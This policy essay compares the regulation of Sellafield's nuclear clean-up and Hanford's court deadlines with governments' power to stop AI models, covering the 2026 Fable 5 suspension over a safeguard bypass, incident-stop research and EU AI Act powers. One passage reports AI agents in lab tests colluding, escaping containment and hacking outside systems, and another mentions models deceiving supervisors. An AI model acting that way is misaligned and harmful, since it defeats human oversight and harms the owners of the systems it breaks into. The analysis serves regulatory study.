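ONR has also tried to put pressure on Sellafield Ltd through its owner, the NDA. In June 2023, ONR wrote to the NDA, arguing that it should do more to support the company and hold it to account for delivery, safety and security, partly because the NDA has legal duties of its own. This was a sensible approach because the NDA sets the company's annual targets and divides up the money, neither of which ONR can do. But the letter had no legal force, and in sending it ONR was in effect admitting that it wanted help.

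The chief executive and four other executives then left, and the NDA announced a new chair for the company's board in May 2024. The National Audit Office says these changes came after the letter and the bonus dispute, but does not say that either caused them. It also found early signs of a better culture, such as managers being more willing to confront problems. The NDA, as owner, was still reluctant to be severe about missed targets. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the NDA's chief executive, David Peattie, said he would not "overcriticise" the company for missing a target because it had put safety first. Chris Kane, an MP on the committee, replied that anyone could use safety as a "get out of jail free card".

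A mistake while emptying the silo could be catastrophic, and a manager who fears punishment for delay may take risks. But the silo becomes more dangerous with age, so delay is not automatically the safe choice.

### Who can move a clean-up date?

ONR's main legal power over the timetable comes from Licence Condition 35, which requires a decommissioning programme for each plant. Sellafield's most important dates are its key decommissioning milestones. In February 2011, the regulator, then an agency of the Health and Safety Executive, issued a specification covering the company's arrangements for setting and changing these milestones, and it approved the arrangements that May. The company has had to follow them since and cannot change them without permission. ONR approved revised versions in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2024 (ONR, *Approval of revised arrangements under Licence Condition 35(4)*, 2024).

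ONR approves Sellafield Ltd's procedure for managing decommissioning milestones, not the dates themselves, which can change under it. ONR's *Approval of Sellafield Ltd's arrangements for key decommissioning milestones under LC35(4)* (2026) notes that the form recording each milestone is not an approved document. The company classifies each proposed change by importance, and it can make a change in the top class, Category 1, only after ONR has responded in writing. ONR can therefore influence major changes, but no statute or licence condition fixes the year in which a silo must be empty.

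The National Audit Office has collected the dates for "bulk retrieval", when most of the waste has been removed and the risk falls sharply. The last two columns show how far away bulk retrieval was when each date was current.

| Building | Set in 2011 | Forecast in 2018 | Agreed by 2024 | Years left in 2011 | Years left in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 | 25 | 35 |
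| First Generation Magnox Storage Pond | 2034 | 2033 | 2045 | 23 | 21 |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 2023 | 2030 | 2036 | 12 | 12 |

In 2011, the cladding silo was expected to be empty in 12 years. In 2024, the estimate was still 12 years, and the estimated time left to empty the swarf silo had grown by ten years.

The 2018 dates in the middle column were the company's best estimates, whereas the agreed milestones are the latest dates that it and ONR will accept. Part of the jump after 2018 may therefore come from replacing a likely date with a latest acceptable one. In 2023, ONR still described the swarf silo plan as finishing between 2045 and 2050. Comparing the 2011 milestones with the current ones avoids most of this problem and still shows slippage of 23, 11 and 13 years.

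The delays were due partly to bad luck and partly to bad management. The National Audit Office blames them on deteriorating buildings, staff shortages, equipment breakdowns and the pandemic. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) similarly attributes slower progress to technical difficulties, unreliable equipment and supply chain problems. The early dates were also guesses about work that nobody had done, since in 2011 the company had yet to lift any waste out of either silo.

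The published dates appear to have held since 2024, although in September of that year Sellafield Ltd judged that work on the Magnox pond and the cladding silo was already behind the new plan and that both needed recovery plans. In March 2025, its chief executive, Euan Hutton, told MPs that the swarf silo was still within the range for 2059. ONR's 2026 approval was mostly administrative and set no new dates, but it added a useful rule that a change now counts as Category 1 if it would significantly affect other milestones.

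The timetable also faces other pressures. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that Sellafield has reviewed its whole site plan, changing the order, cost and future funding of work. After the government's 2025 spending settlement, the NDA group also deferred some activities, which will keep some sites running for longer. The NDA does not link either change to the three buildings. Inspectors have spent a year testing whether the plans for the silos are credible. They rated organisational capability amber in ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026) and green in a companion ONR record.

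### Does a deadline that moves still constrain anyone?

MPs put roughly this question to the people in charge. Clive Betts suggested that the targets were really aspirations, and Hutton answered that each was "an aspiration against an absolute need". Kane then asked about 2039, when Sellafield aims to finish turning its most radioactive liquid waste into glass. Hutton agreed that the date was arbitrary, in that no engineering limit required it, and said he had to motivate his staff. Lee McDonough, a senior civil servant, objected that the targets were not arbitrary and were the best judgements available.

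A deadline can be carefully judged and still have little force. If the company asks for another five years and ONR refuses, the machines will not arrive any sooner. ONR could then prosecute, which would cost public money, or order work to stop, which would lengthen the delay. Both ONR and the company know that ONR has no good way to punish a refusal to hurry. In practice, ONR has a strong incentive to agree to any new date that comes with a decent explanation.

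Requiring an explanation still has some value. To move an important milestone, the company has to make its case to ONR and get a written response. Inspectors can then challenge its assumptions, and auditors can use the record to calculate the delay. Without milestones, Sellafield could have fallen 23 years behind on the swarf silo with much less scrutiny.

Almost everyone who agreed to a deadline 35 years away will have retired before it arrives. Changes approved in 2024 try to deal with this problem. Each milestone now has "key performance measures", which describe what the company needs to achieve, and "key performance indicators", which track the work in progress. ONR first assessed the scheme at the cladding silo and found it a significant improvement because it gave a clearer and more balanced view of progress.

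The scheme was meant to catch lapses, but it had small lapses of its own at the start. The company's internal oversight team found that the scheme lacked proper corporate governance. Sellafield Ltd said it would fix this by the end of August 2024, but in mid-August it could not say whether it would meet the deadline. The oversight team had promised quarterly reviews, then planned its second for October, eight months after its first.

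Short-term targets can mislead in another way. Over three years, Sellafield Ltd met between 76% and 82% of its annual targets, but it did badly on those that would reduce the hazard most. It did meet its target for the swarf silo in 2023–24 by removing 23 boxes of waste, exactly the number needed for an acceptable score, but the long-term plan calls for 546 boxes a year by the mid-2030s. Hutton pointed out that three machines will be working by then instead of one, and output from new equipment does tend to start slowly. Still, a company can meet its annual targets for years before anyone finds out whether the final date was realistic.

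The milestones, then, oblige Sellafield Ltd to explain itself more than to finish the work. They would probably have more force if ONR tied them to nearer-term steps that the company can control, such as having a second machine in service by a certain month. The newer indicators partly do this.

### The leak that ONR found lawful

The swarf silo has leaked before. In the 1970s, workers digging foundations for an extension found radioactive contamination around the base of the original building. The silo normally lost about 5 cubic metres of water a month, mostly through evaporation, but losses rose to as much as 3 cubic metres a day before gradually falling. ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, concluded that there was no present danger. It also decided that trying to plug the leak was not justified, because the repair would be difficult and might damage the structure.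 It told the operator to develop a way to remove the waste.

The leak returned before the operator had removed any waste. According to ONR's published position on the silo, Sellafield Ltd reported in November 2019 that losses were rising. They had reached about 1.3 cubic metres a day by December and around 2.4 by April 2021. Hutton told MPs in March 2025 that the rate had been steady at 2.1 for a couple of years. Luke Charters, another committee member, calculated that this would fill an Olympic swimming pool roughly every three years.

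Licence Condition 34 requires Sellafield Ltd to contain radioactive material so that it cannot leak, "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR investigated and found that the company had broken this condition. ONR sent an enforcement letter rather than prosecuting, and set ten actions, including studying the chemistry of the leak, showing that the building could withstand it and looking for ways to reduce it.

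ONR later judged that the company was complying with Condition 34, even though the silo was still leaking and would probably leak for decades more. The condition requires only what is reasonably practicable, and by then the company had shown ONR that it understood the leak and was working on the available options. Since nobody could stop the leak safely in the short term, the law did not require the company to stop it.

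The case for living with the leak depends on comparing its danger with that of an earthquake. Sellafield Ltd modelled leaks considerably larger than any seen so far and estimated a peak risk of about 1 in a billion a year to people outside the site. Most of the radioactivity sticks to clay close to the building. But an earthquake of a size expected about once in a thousand years could break the walls above ground and release large amounts of liquid. The earthquake danger makes the silo intolerable, and plugging the leak would not remove it. Emptying the silo would remove the source of both dangers.

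ONR therefore judged retrieval to be the remedy, and the Environment Agency supports it. The company is also studying whether it could stir the waste to disrupt the flow of water, or empty the compartments in an order that reduces the leak. It is considering measures in the ground too, near the building and further away. All of these options would take several years to develop.

Reducing one of the two dangers sooner can still mean taking longer to reduce the other. Hutton told MPs that concentrating on the original building would reduce the leak sooner but delay emptying the whole silo. In 2023, the company planned to start on the leaking part in 2025. In March 2025, it was still commissioning the second of the machines it was counting on to reduce the waste there.

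ONR's position looks reasonable on these figures, but it relies heavily on the company's understanding of conditions underground. Operators detect the leak by tracking how much water the silo loses, and the more precise of their two calculations usually arrives about two months late. The company uses 13 monitoring boreholes within 50 metres to study the known leak, but does not rely on them to detect a new one. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked whether the clay might eventually fill up like a sponge and let the radioactivity through. Hutton said the models did not predict this and measurements so far agreed with them. The company's plan recommends rethinking its approach if the leak exceeds 25 cubic metres a day, about eight times the worst rate in the 1970s.

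ONR compelled better analysis, a search for remedies and continued monitoring, all of which matter if the leak from the nuclear silo gets worse. It could not compel the operator to stop the leak, which is what most people would want from a regulator.

### Have American courts done better?

The United States has tried putting clean-up deadlines under court control. The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and has 177 underground tanks, which hold about 56 million US gallons (210,000 cubic metres) of radioactive and chemical waste. The federal Department of Energy owns the site and has to clean it up.

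In 1989, the department signed the Tri-Party Agreement with Washington State and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, committing itself to enforceable deadlines. The state is in a stronger position than ONR in one respect, because it is a separate government that neither owns the site nor pays for the clean-up, and it can take the owner to court.

The first timetable required the department to have a plant turning high-level waste into glass by 1999 and to empty all 149 of the older, single-walled tanks by 2018. The department met neither deadline. Washington State sued in 2008, and the case ended in 2010 with a consent decree, a settlement that a federal judge can enforce. The decree required the glass plant to start in 2019 and be fully working by 2022. A related change to the Tri-Party Agreement gave the department until 2040 to empty the old tanks.

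The department ran into serious technical problems at the plant and said it could not meet the new dates either. In 2016, the judge amended the decree. The plant now had to start processing the less radioactive "low-activity" waste by the end of 2023 and the high-level waste by 2033, and the whole plant had to be working by 2036. The pandemic then pushed the first of these dates back to 2025.

The plant made its first glass from low-activity tank waste in October 2025, in time for the court's revised deadline. This was an achievement, but it came 26 years after the original date and dealt with the easier waste. By then, the department had emptied roughly 20 of the 149 old tanks. A January 2025 agreement kept 2033 as the date for high-level waste.

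Hanford's dates have therefore slipped about as badly as Sellafield's. Between 1989 and 2016, the start of high-level glassmaking moved back by 34 years, or about 1.3 years for every year that passed. From 2011 to 2024, the dates for the three Sellafield buildings slipped by between 0.8 and 1.8 years per year. The comparison is rough, since the Hanford date marks the start of a process and the Sellafield dates mark the end of one, but it gives no sign that a judge can make first-of-a-kind engineering go faster. When the department could not meet a date, the court set a later one, much as ONR does.

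Hanford is a similar case. In 2021, the US Department of Energy announced that a tank called B-109 was leaking about 3.5 gallons (13 litres) a day. Washington State could have gone to court to demand that the tank be emptied immediately. Instead, in 2022, it agreed measures with the department that included covering the ground to keep rain out and planning for future leaks. The tank leaks far less than the swarf silo, but the wastes differ, so the volumes are a poor guide to the relative danger.

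Court supervision helped most with narrower demands. The 2010 decree required the department to empty ten named tanks by September 2014, and it finished the last in 2017. Three years is a long delay by ordinary standards, but fairly short for Hanford or Sellafield. In 2016, the judge also ordered the department to obtain a spare for a vital part of the evaporator that frees up space in the tanks, which it could do simply by buying one.

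The decree also made it harder to abandon a commitment. In September 2025, weeks before the glass plant was due to start, Senator Patty Murray said the Energy Secretary had told her he planned to hold it back. The department denied any change of plan, and Washington's governor threatened to sue. The plant opened on time. It may have done so anyway, but by then the building was finished and the remaining obstacle was a decision, which a court can order.

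## What can governments compel from suppliers of AI that people depend on?

A supplier that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off every user in an evening, so a government can get the model shut off quickly. ONR can't get Sellafield's worst buildings emptied quickly, because clearing a silo takes much longer, whatever it orders. The US government used its power over AI suppliers against Anthropic in June 2026. The order took effect within hours, but it cut off far more people than officials intended, and nobody had settled beforehand what Anthropic would have to do to offer the model again.

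### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with a set of classifiers added, smaller AI systems that checked each request. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the classifiers sent requests about cyber security, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

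Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down and did not explain the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both versions. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

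American users also lost access, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. It later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the response was disproportionate. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem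 down, but it named the models, so others can check its claim. The government has not published its reasons. Based on the public evidence, the bypass probably gave attackers little they could not already get.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

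### What users lost

Developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some companies lost a lot of speed. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand.

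About 100 cyber security leaders called for the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). If they were right, the harm was in attacks that defenders would otherwise have prevented, which is very hard to measure afterwards.

Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders worried American rules could cut off their projects at any time. Their citizens had come to use a model that only another country's government could order shut off, without having to ask them first.

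Still, Fable 5 was about as easy to withdraw as a popular AI model can be. It had been public for only three days, and the order left Anthropic's other models running. Users got no notice, so N in the earlier formula was zero, but R, the time needed to get a substitute going, was probably between a few minutes and a few days for most work. Almost nobody had yet dismissed staff, redesigned a service or let a skill lapse because of Fable 5 in particular. By contrast, the same government took about seven months to remove Claude from its own classified networks, where staff at first had no approved substitute.

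### A blunt order with an uncertain legal basis

ONR has clear legal powers at the swarf silo but little leverage, whereas in June the US government had leverage but unclear legal powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control "technology" as well as goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, and it had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

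Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and they are an awkward fit. People use Fable 5 by sending it questions over the internet and never receive its weights, and export law has not traditionally treated such remote access as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

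Anthropic complied the same evening anyway. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI received no order, but it delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month because the administration asked, and complained publicly. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies have a strong reason to obey a doubtful order about a current model if they need the government's goodwill to release the next one.

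The order was also imprecise. Officials were worried about a few things the model could do for an attacker, but export law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is an attacker. Anthropic could not sort its users even by nationality, so the government's attempt to block those uses removed the whole product from everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their users. Such controls would make the next export order narrower, but a regulator who wanted to cut off hobbyists and leave hospitals connected would still need the supplier to know what its customers use the model for.

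The process for restarting was the least settled part. A nuclear licensee whose plant ONR has shut down knows it will need a safety case to restart. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was, so they negotiated for weeks, according to CyberScoop, and agreed on new guardrails. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for research. Those promises have little to do with the flaw Amazon reported, and they look like part of what Anthropic conceded in order to restart.

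Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it opens, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Perez gives the reopening some credit for going in stages and depending on evidence, which AI laws almost entirely neglect. That seems fair, but a business deciding whether to retrain its staff or wait would not have known in mid-June whether the model would be gone for a week or a year.

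### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also studied what usually happens when AI does harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that a non-profit maintains. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions, which asked whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, if anything did, and whether anything could have if nothing did. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions for the other 1,400 incidents, each without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided the hard cases himself.

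Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. He did not count a withdrawal after the event as a stop. When a security robot hit a small child at a shopping centre in California, the centre took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the robot had carried on with its round.

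In the other 241 cases, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, as Microsoft did when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. Agencies or governments ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. The remaining 32 stops were automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a "kill switch".

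Perez then examined the 972 cases in which the system was not stopped. In 340, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had put the means in place. He judged that 506 of these lacked a legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. These proportions depend heavily on the kind of harm.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
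|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agentic systems, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, authority was the missing element in only 5 of 35 cases. A new law would do little to help a government stop a robot or software agent if nobody has built a way to stop it.

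The 506 figure depends heavily on one coding choice. Perez coded harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave the screening problem more weight would code many of those cases as technical. If all 236 informational cases were recoded this way, the share lacking legal authority would fall from 80% to 43%. That is a harsh test, since not all of them involve such content, though some of the deepfakes are in other rows.

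Using language models as coders adds to the uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their differences, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. The second result scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no agreement figure for the split between law and technology. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, though he had deliberately chosen difficult ones. He reports that the main pattern holds when he counts only the incidents on which the models agreed from the start.

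The 80% figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that people fail to stop, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include a system that somebody quietly switched off in time. Perez also did not record whether anyone depended on the systems, though one of his examples suggests that dependence can matter. American courts had used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in bail and sentencing decisions for years. Critics documented its errors and defendants challenged it, but it had become part of the courts' routine, and nobody had a procedure for removing it.

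Perez's second survey covered forty AI laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Seven have binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The requirements in the other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold new models, but none provides for halting a model already running.

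This count understates what governments can do, because Perez left out laws that are not mainly about AI. The June order, for example, came from export law, which is not among the forty. But such laws were written for other purposes, and a law about foreigners and technology was unlikely to include a procedure for protecting people who relied on the model.

### What can the European Commission order?

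The EU has the most developed powers of this kind. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or medical patients, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. For a system that sorts patients, this duty falls on the hospital that would have to manage without it. Public authorities can take a system off the market, but Perez points out that they cannot themselves order deployers to stop using it.

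The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, on which other companies build their products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, including through access to its source code. It can require the supplier to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or withdraw or recall the model, and it can restrict the model's availability. Before any of this, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the supplier and make the supplier's offers binding.

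A supplier that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days of sales, whereas Sellafield's fine for its cyber security offences equalled about 65 minutes of its spending. The comparison makes the EU's penalty look tougher because the 3% is a maximum and the Sellafield figure is an actual fine. Still, a fine can hurt a commercial supplier without taking anything away from its users.

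The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers against a large supplier. Its first big cases may be about testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents apart during an internal test, but they found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as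 soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission defeats that argument, it could probably require safer testing without affecting any model that Europeans use. That would be much easier to order than a withdrawal.

### Lighter rules for systems already in use

The AI Act places lighter demands on systems that reached the market early. The high-risk rules apply to an existing system only if somebody later changes its design significantly. Suppliers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Suppliers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

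In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission's proposal for that law also moved the cut-off for existing systems to match the new start dates. If the final law kept that change, suppliers have 16 to 24 months longer than under the original Act to sell systems that never have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes.

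There are decent reasons for the exemption. Suppliers could not have designed an old system to meet rules that did not exist, and without it a hospital might have to give up a useful tool overnight because the supplier could not produce the paperwork. But the high-risk rules require record-keeping, human oversight and a safe way to halt the system. The exempt systems are therefore the most likely to lack these features, and they will have had the longest time to become entrenched. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs alone, because a significant improvement would bring the system under the full rules. A hospital that buys a triage tool in November 2027 could still be using it in 2037 with no logs and no tested way to turn it off, which would give a regulator a problem similar to that of a legacy nuclear building.

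The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows old buildings some leniency, but the licensee must still close the gaps with modern standards that it reasonably can. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital keep its tool but require, for example, proper logs within a year.

The exemption may be a smaller problem than it sounds, because AI models don't stay in use as long as nuclear facilities. GPT-4o, for example, left ChatGPT well before the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models. A product that relies on a model in the supplier's data centre has to change when the supplier retires that model, and regulators may well treat the change as significant, which would end the exemption. The exemption matters more for tools that run a fixed model on the deployer's own machines, where nothing forces an update.

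### Is the threat to switch off an empty one?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully, which meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control. It would also have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Druzin and colleagues note that the bill was partly about models so advanced that nobody was known to have built one. The legislators evidently expected that such a model might be supporting something important by the time anyone needed to stop it. But they left the developer to weigh the risk of disruption, even though its income would depend on keeping the model running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

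The case for calling a stop order an empty threat is simple. Let F be the harm that a faulty system will do over the next month, and W the harm that its users will suffer over the same month if the regulator withdraws it. A regulator who cares about the public will order a withdrawal only if

F > W

The supplier can make the same calculation. As people come to depend on the system, W rises, and the supplier can get away with worse faults. Its customers will plead on its behalf, so it does not have to threaten anyone. The Pentagon allowed itself six months when it was itself dependent on Claude. Rozenshtein thinks both sides wanted a quick settlement after the June order, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

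A regulator does not have to choose between everything and nothing, though. Suppose a narrower measure would remove f of the harm and cost users w. The regulator can believably order it whenever

f > w

even if a full withdrawal would do more harm than good. Take the emergency department's triage tool again, with invented numbers. It ranks children badly, and three a month come to serious harm as a result. Taking the tool away tonight would seriously harm 20 patients in the first month, so nobody believes the regulator will do it. But if nurses ranked only the children by hand, they might make one serious mistake a month. That order prevents three cases at the cost of one, and the supplier has to take it seriously.

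Much of what governments have done is of this sort. The June dispute ended with one behaviour blocked and the model's other abilities restored. Mythos 5 returned to some organisations before others. The Pentagon's phase-out was a staged replacement. For agents, Perez describes "soft stops", which take away an agent's permissions or tools and leave the rest of it running. In July 2026, members of the House proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

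Dependence protects a supplier only from penalties that fall on its users first, so a regulator could also stop the supplier from taking on new customers. As with closing the silos to new waste, the existing danger would remain, but the freeze would keep W from growing and hurt the supplier every month until it fixed the problem, without harming current users. Delaying the supplier's next model would work in much the same way, and OpenAI's response in June suggests that suppliers care a great deal about such delays.

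Partial measures can fail in several ways. Some faults aren't confined to one feature. If a model is deceiving its supervisors, turning off one feature may achieve very little, and an agent that can get around restrictions may get around a partial one. The supplier usually has to build the measure and is often the first to say that it works. A foreign supplier can leave the country rather than comply, which would cause the withdrawal the regulator was trying to avoid. A regulator could also keep accepting small restrictions on a system it should have been replacing, much as ONR kept agreeing to later dates for the silos. Setting a date by which the deployer must have a working fallback would help with this last problem, since each month of preparation lowers W and makes the full order believable again.

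On balance, dependence makes an order to shut down an AI system much less useful, but a regulator still has considerable leverage if someone has built narrower controls that can restrict part of the system. No such controls were ready in June, so everyone went without Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks while Anthropic trained a classifier, tested it with the government and got the model back into service. A regulator could ask for these controls, and proof that they work, before a release. Refusing to allow a release at that stage does users little harm because they have not yet built anything around the model.

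## How closely should a regulator work with the operator?

A regulator has to know a system well before it can ask for anything narrower than a shutdown, and the company that runs the system holds most of that knowledge. Inspectors can learn it by spending a lot of time with the company, but they may grow too sympathetic to the company. ONR decided in 2014 to work much more closely with Sellafield Ltd. In 2026 some AI companies began letting outside evaluators into their offices, which creates the same risk that the evaluators will grow too sympathetic.

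### Why ONR changed course in 2014

In 2013, Sellafield Ltd paused its project to empty the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, which had taken its last waste 41 years earlier. Costs were spiralling, and nobody was sure the plan would work. According to McFadden, the company blamed an overly restrictive safety culture, too much reliance on complicated engineering, and worsening relations between the organisations involved.

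ONR concluded that its own methods were also delaying the removal of hazards. It had come to rely too heavily on procedure, which discouraged new ideas, and had regulated each building separately. An inspector may be right to ask for new fire doors at a minor store, but while engineers are fitting them, they aren't working on the silo. Dozens of such requests can keep a company busy without making the site much safer.

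Unrealistic standards caused delay too. Engineers designed elaborate solutions for buildings that were in too poor a condition to ever meet modern expectations. People were also slow to accept that removing waste temporarily increases the risk, so they often did nothing while the buildings continued to decay.

ONR adopted enabling regulation, which means working with licensees to find lawful solutions while keeping its enforcement powers. It set out eight themes for Sellafield and kept all eight in its strategy for 2020–25.

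| Theme | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Common priorities | Everyone puts the projects that remove the most hazard first |
| Effective use of resources | Sellafield Ltd's internal regulators handle more of the lower-priority work |
| Removal of blockers and bureaucracy | ONR and the company drop steps that add nothing to safety |
| Removal of distraction and diversions | ONR checks that its own demands don't pull people away from the worst buildings |
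| Incentives and disincentives | ONR considers what drives the company to remove hazards |
| Fit-for-purpose solutions | The company can use simpler methods that suit the building |
| Balance of risk | ONR accepts some extra risk now in return for less later |
| Communications | The organisations warn one another, and the public, about what is coming |

Several of these themes restrain ONR more than the company. At the cladding silo, for example, the company needed ONR's permission to install the retrieval equipment and later to test it with real waste. ONR did not require permission for the tests in between, which used no radioactive material and were the stage where a mistake would do the least harm.

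ONR insists that a "fit for purpose" solution must still be lawful and pass the ALARP test, though the phrase may sound like a euphemism for lower standards. But the test makes allowances for old buildings, so inspectors have considerable room for judgement.

### Six organisations, and a queue outside

The owner and the government also need to agree on priorities with the regulator and the company. At Sellafield, the "G6" group brings together ONR, the Environment Agency, Sellafield Ltd, the NDA, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and UK Government Investments, which oversees the NDA's governance for the department. Without a group like this, the owner could tell the company to save money on a project that the regulator wanted finished first.

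Sellafield Ltd needs Treasury approval for any spending above £100 million, but the Treasury is not one of the six. The National Audit Office found that 12 large business cases approved in 2022–23 and 2023–24 took 8.6 months on average, slightly longer than in 2018. The slowest took almost a year. The Treasury is formally involved at the end of the process, and its officials told the auditors that they could not always see how Sellafield had reached its decisions. A government review in 2021 had called for "more radical thinking" about the process. So while ONR was cutting its own procedures, Sellafield still waited most of a year for approval of large business cases.

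### Did enabling regulation speed up the clean-up?

By December 2023, Sellafield Ltd had started removing waste from all four ponds and silos. This was progress, since it had removed none from either silo before 2022, but the amounts were very small. The percentages below compare each year's result with the level rated "acceptable" in the company's own plan.

| Building | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
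|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 0 boxes (0%) | 19 boxes (211%) | 23 boxes (100%) |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 0 boxes (0%) | 0 boxes (0%) | 1 box (13%) |

The 211% figure is high only because the company had aimed for nine boxes. The amount of waste it removed from the two ponds fell by 87%, from 501 units in 2019–20 to 65 in 2022–23. It also lowered its target for the ponds from about 550 units to about 144 over the last two of those years, and still missed it each time.

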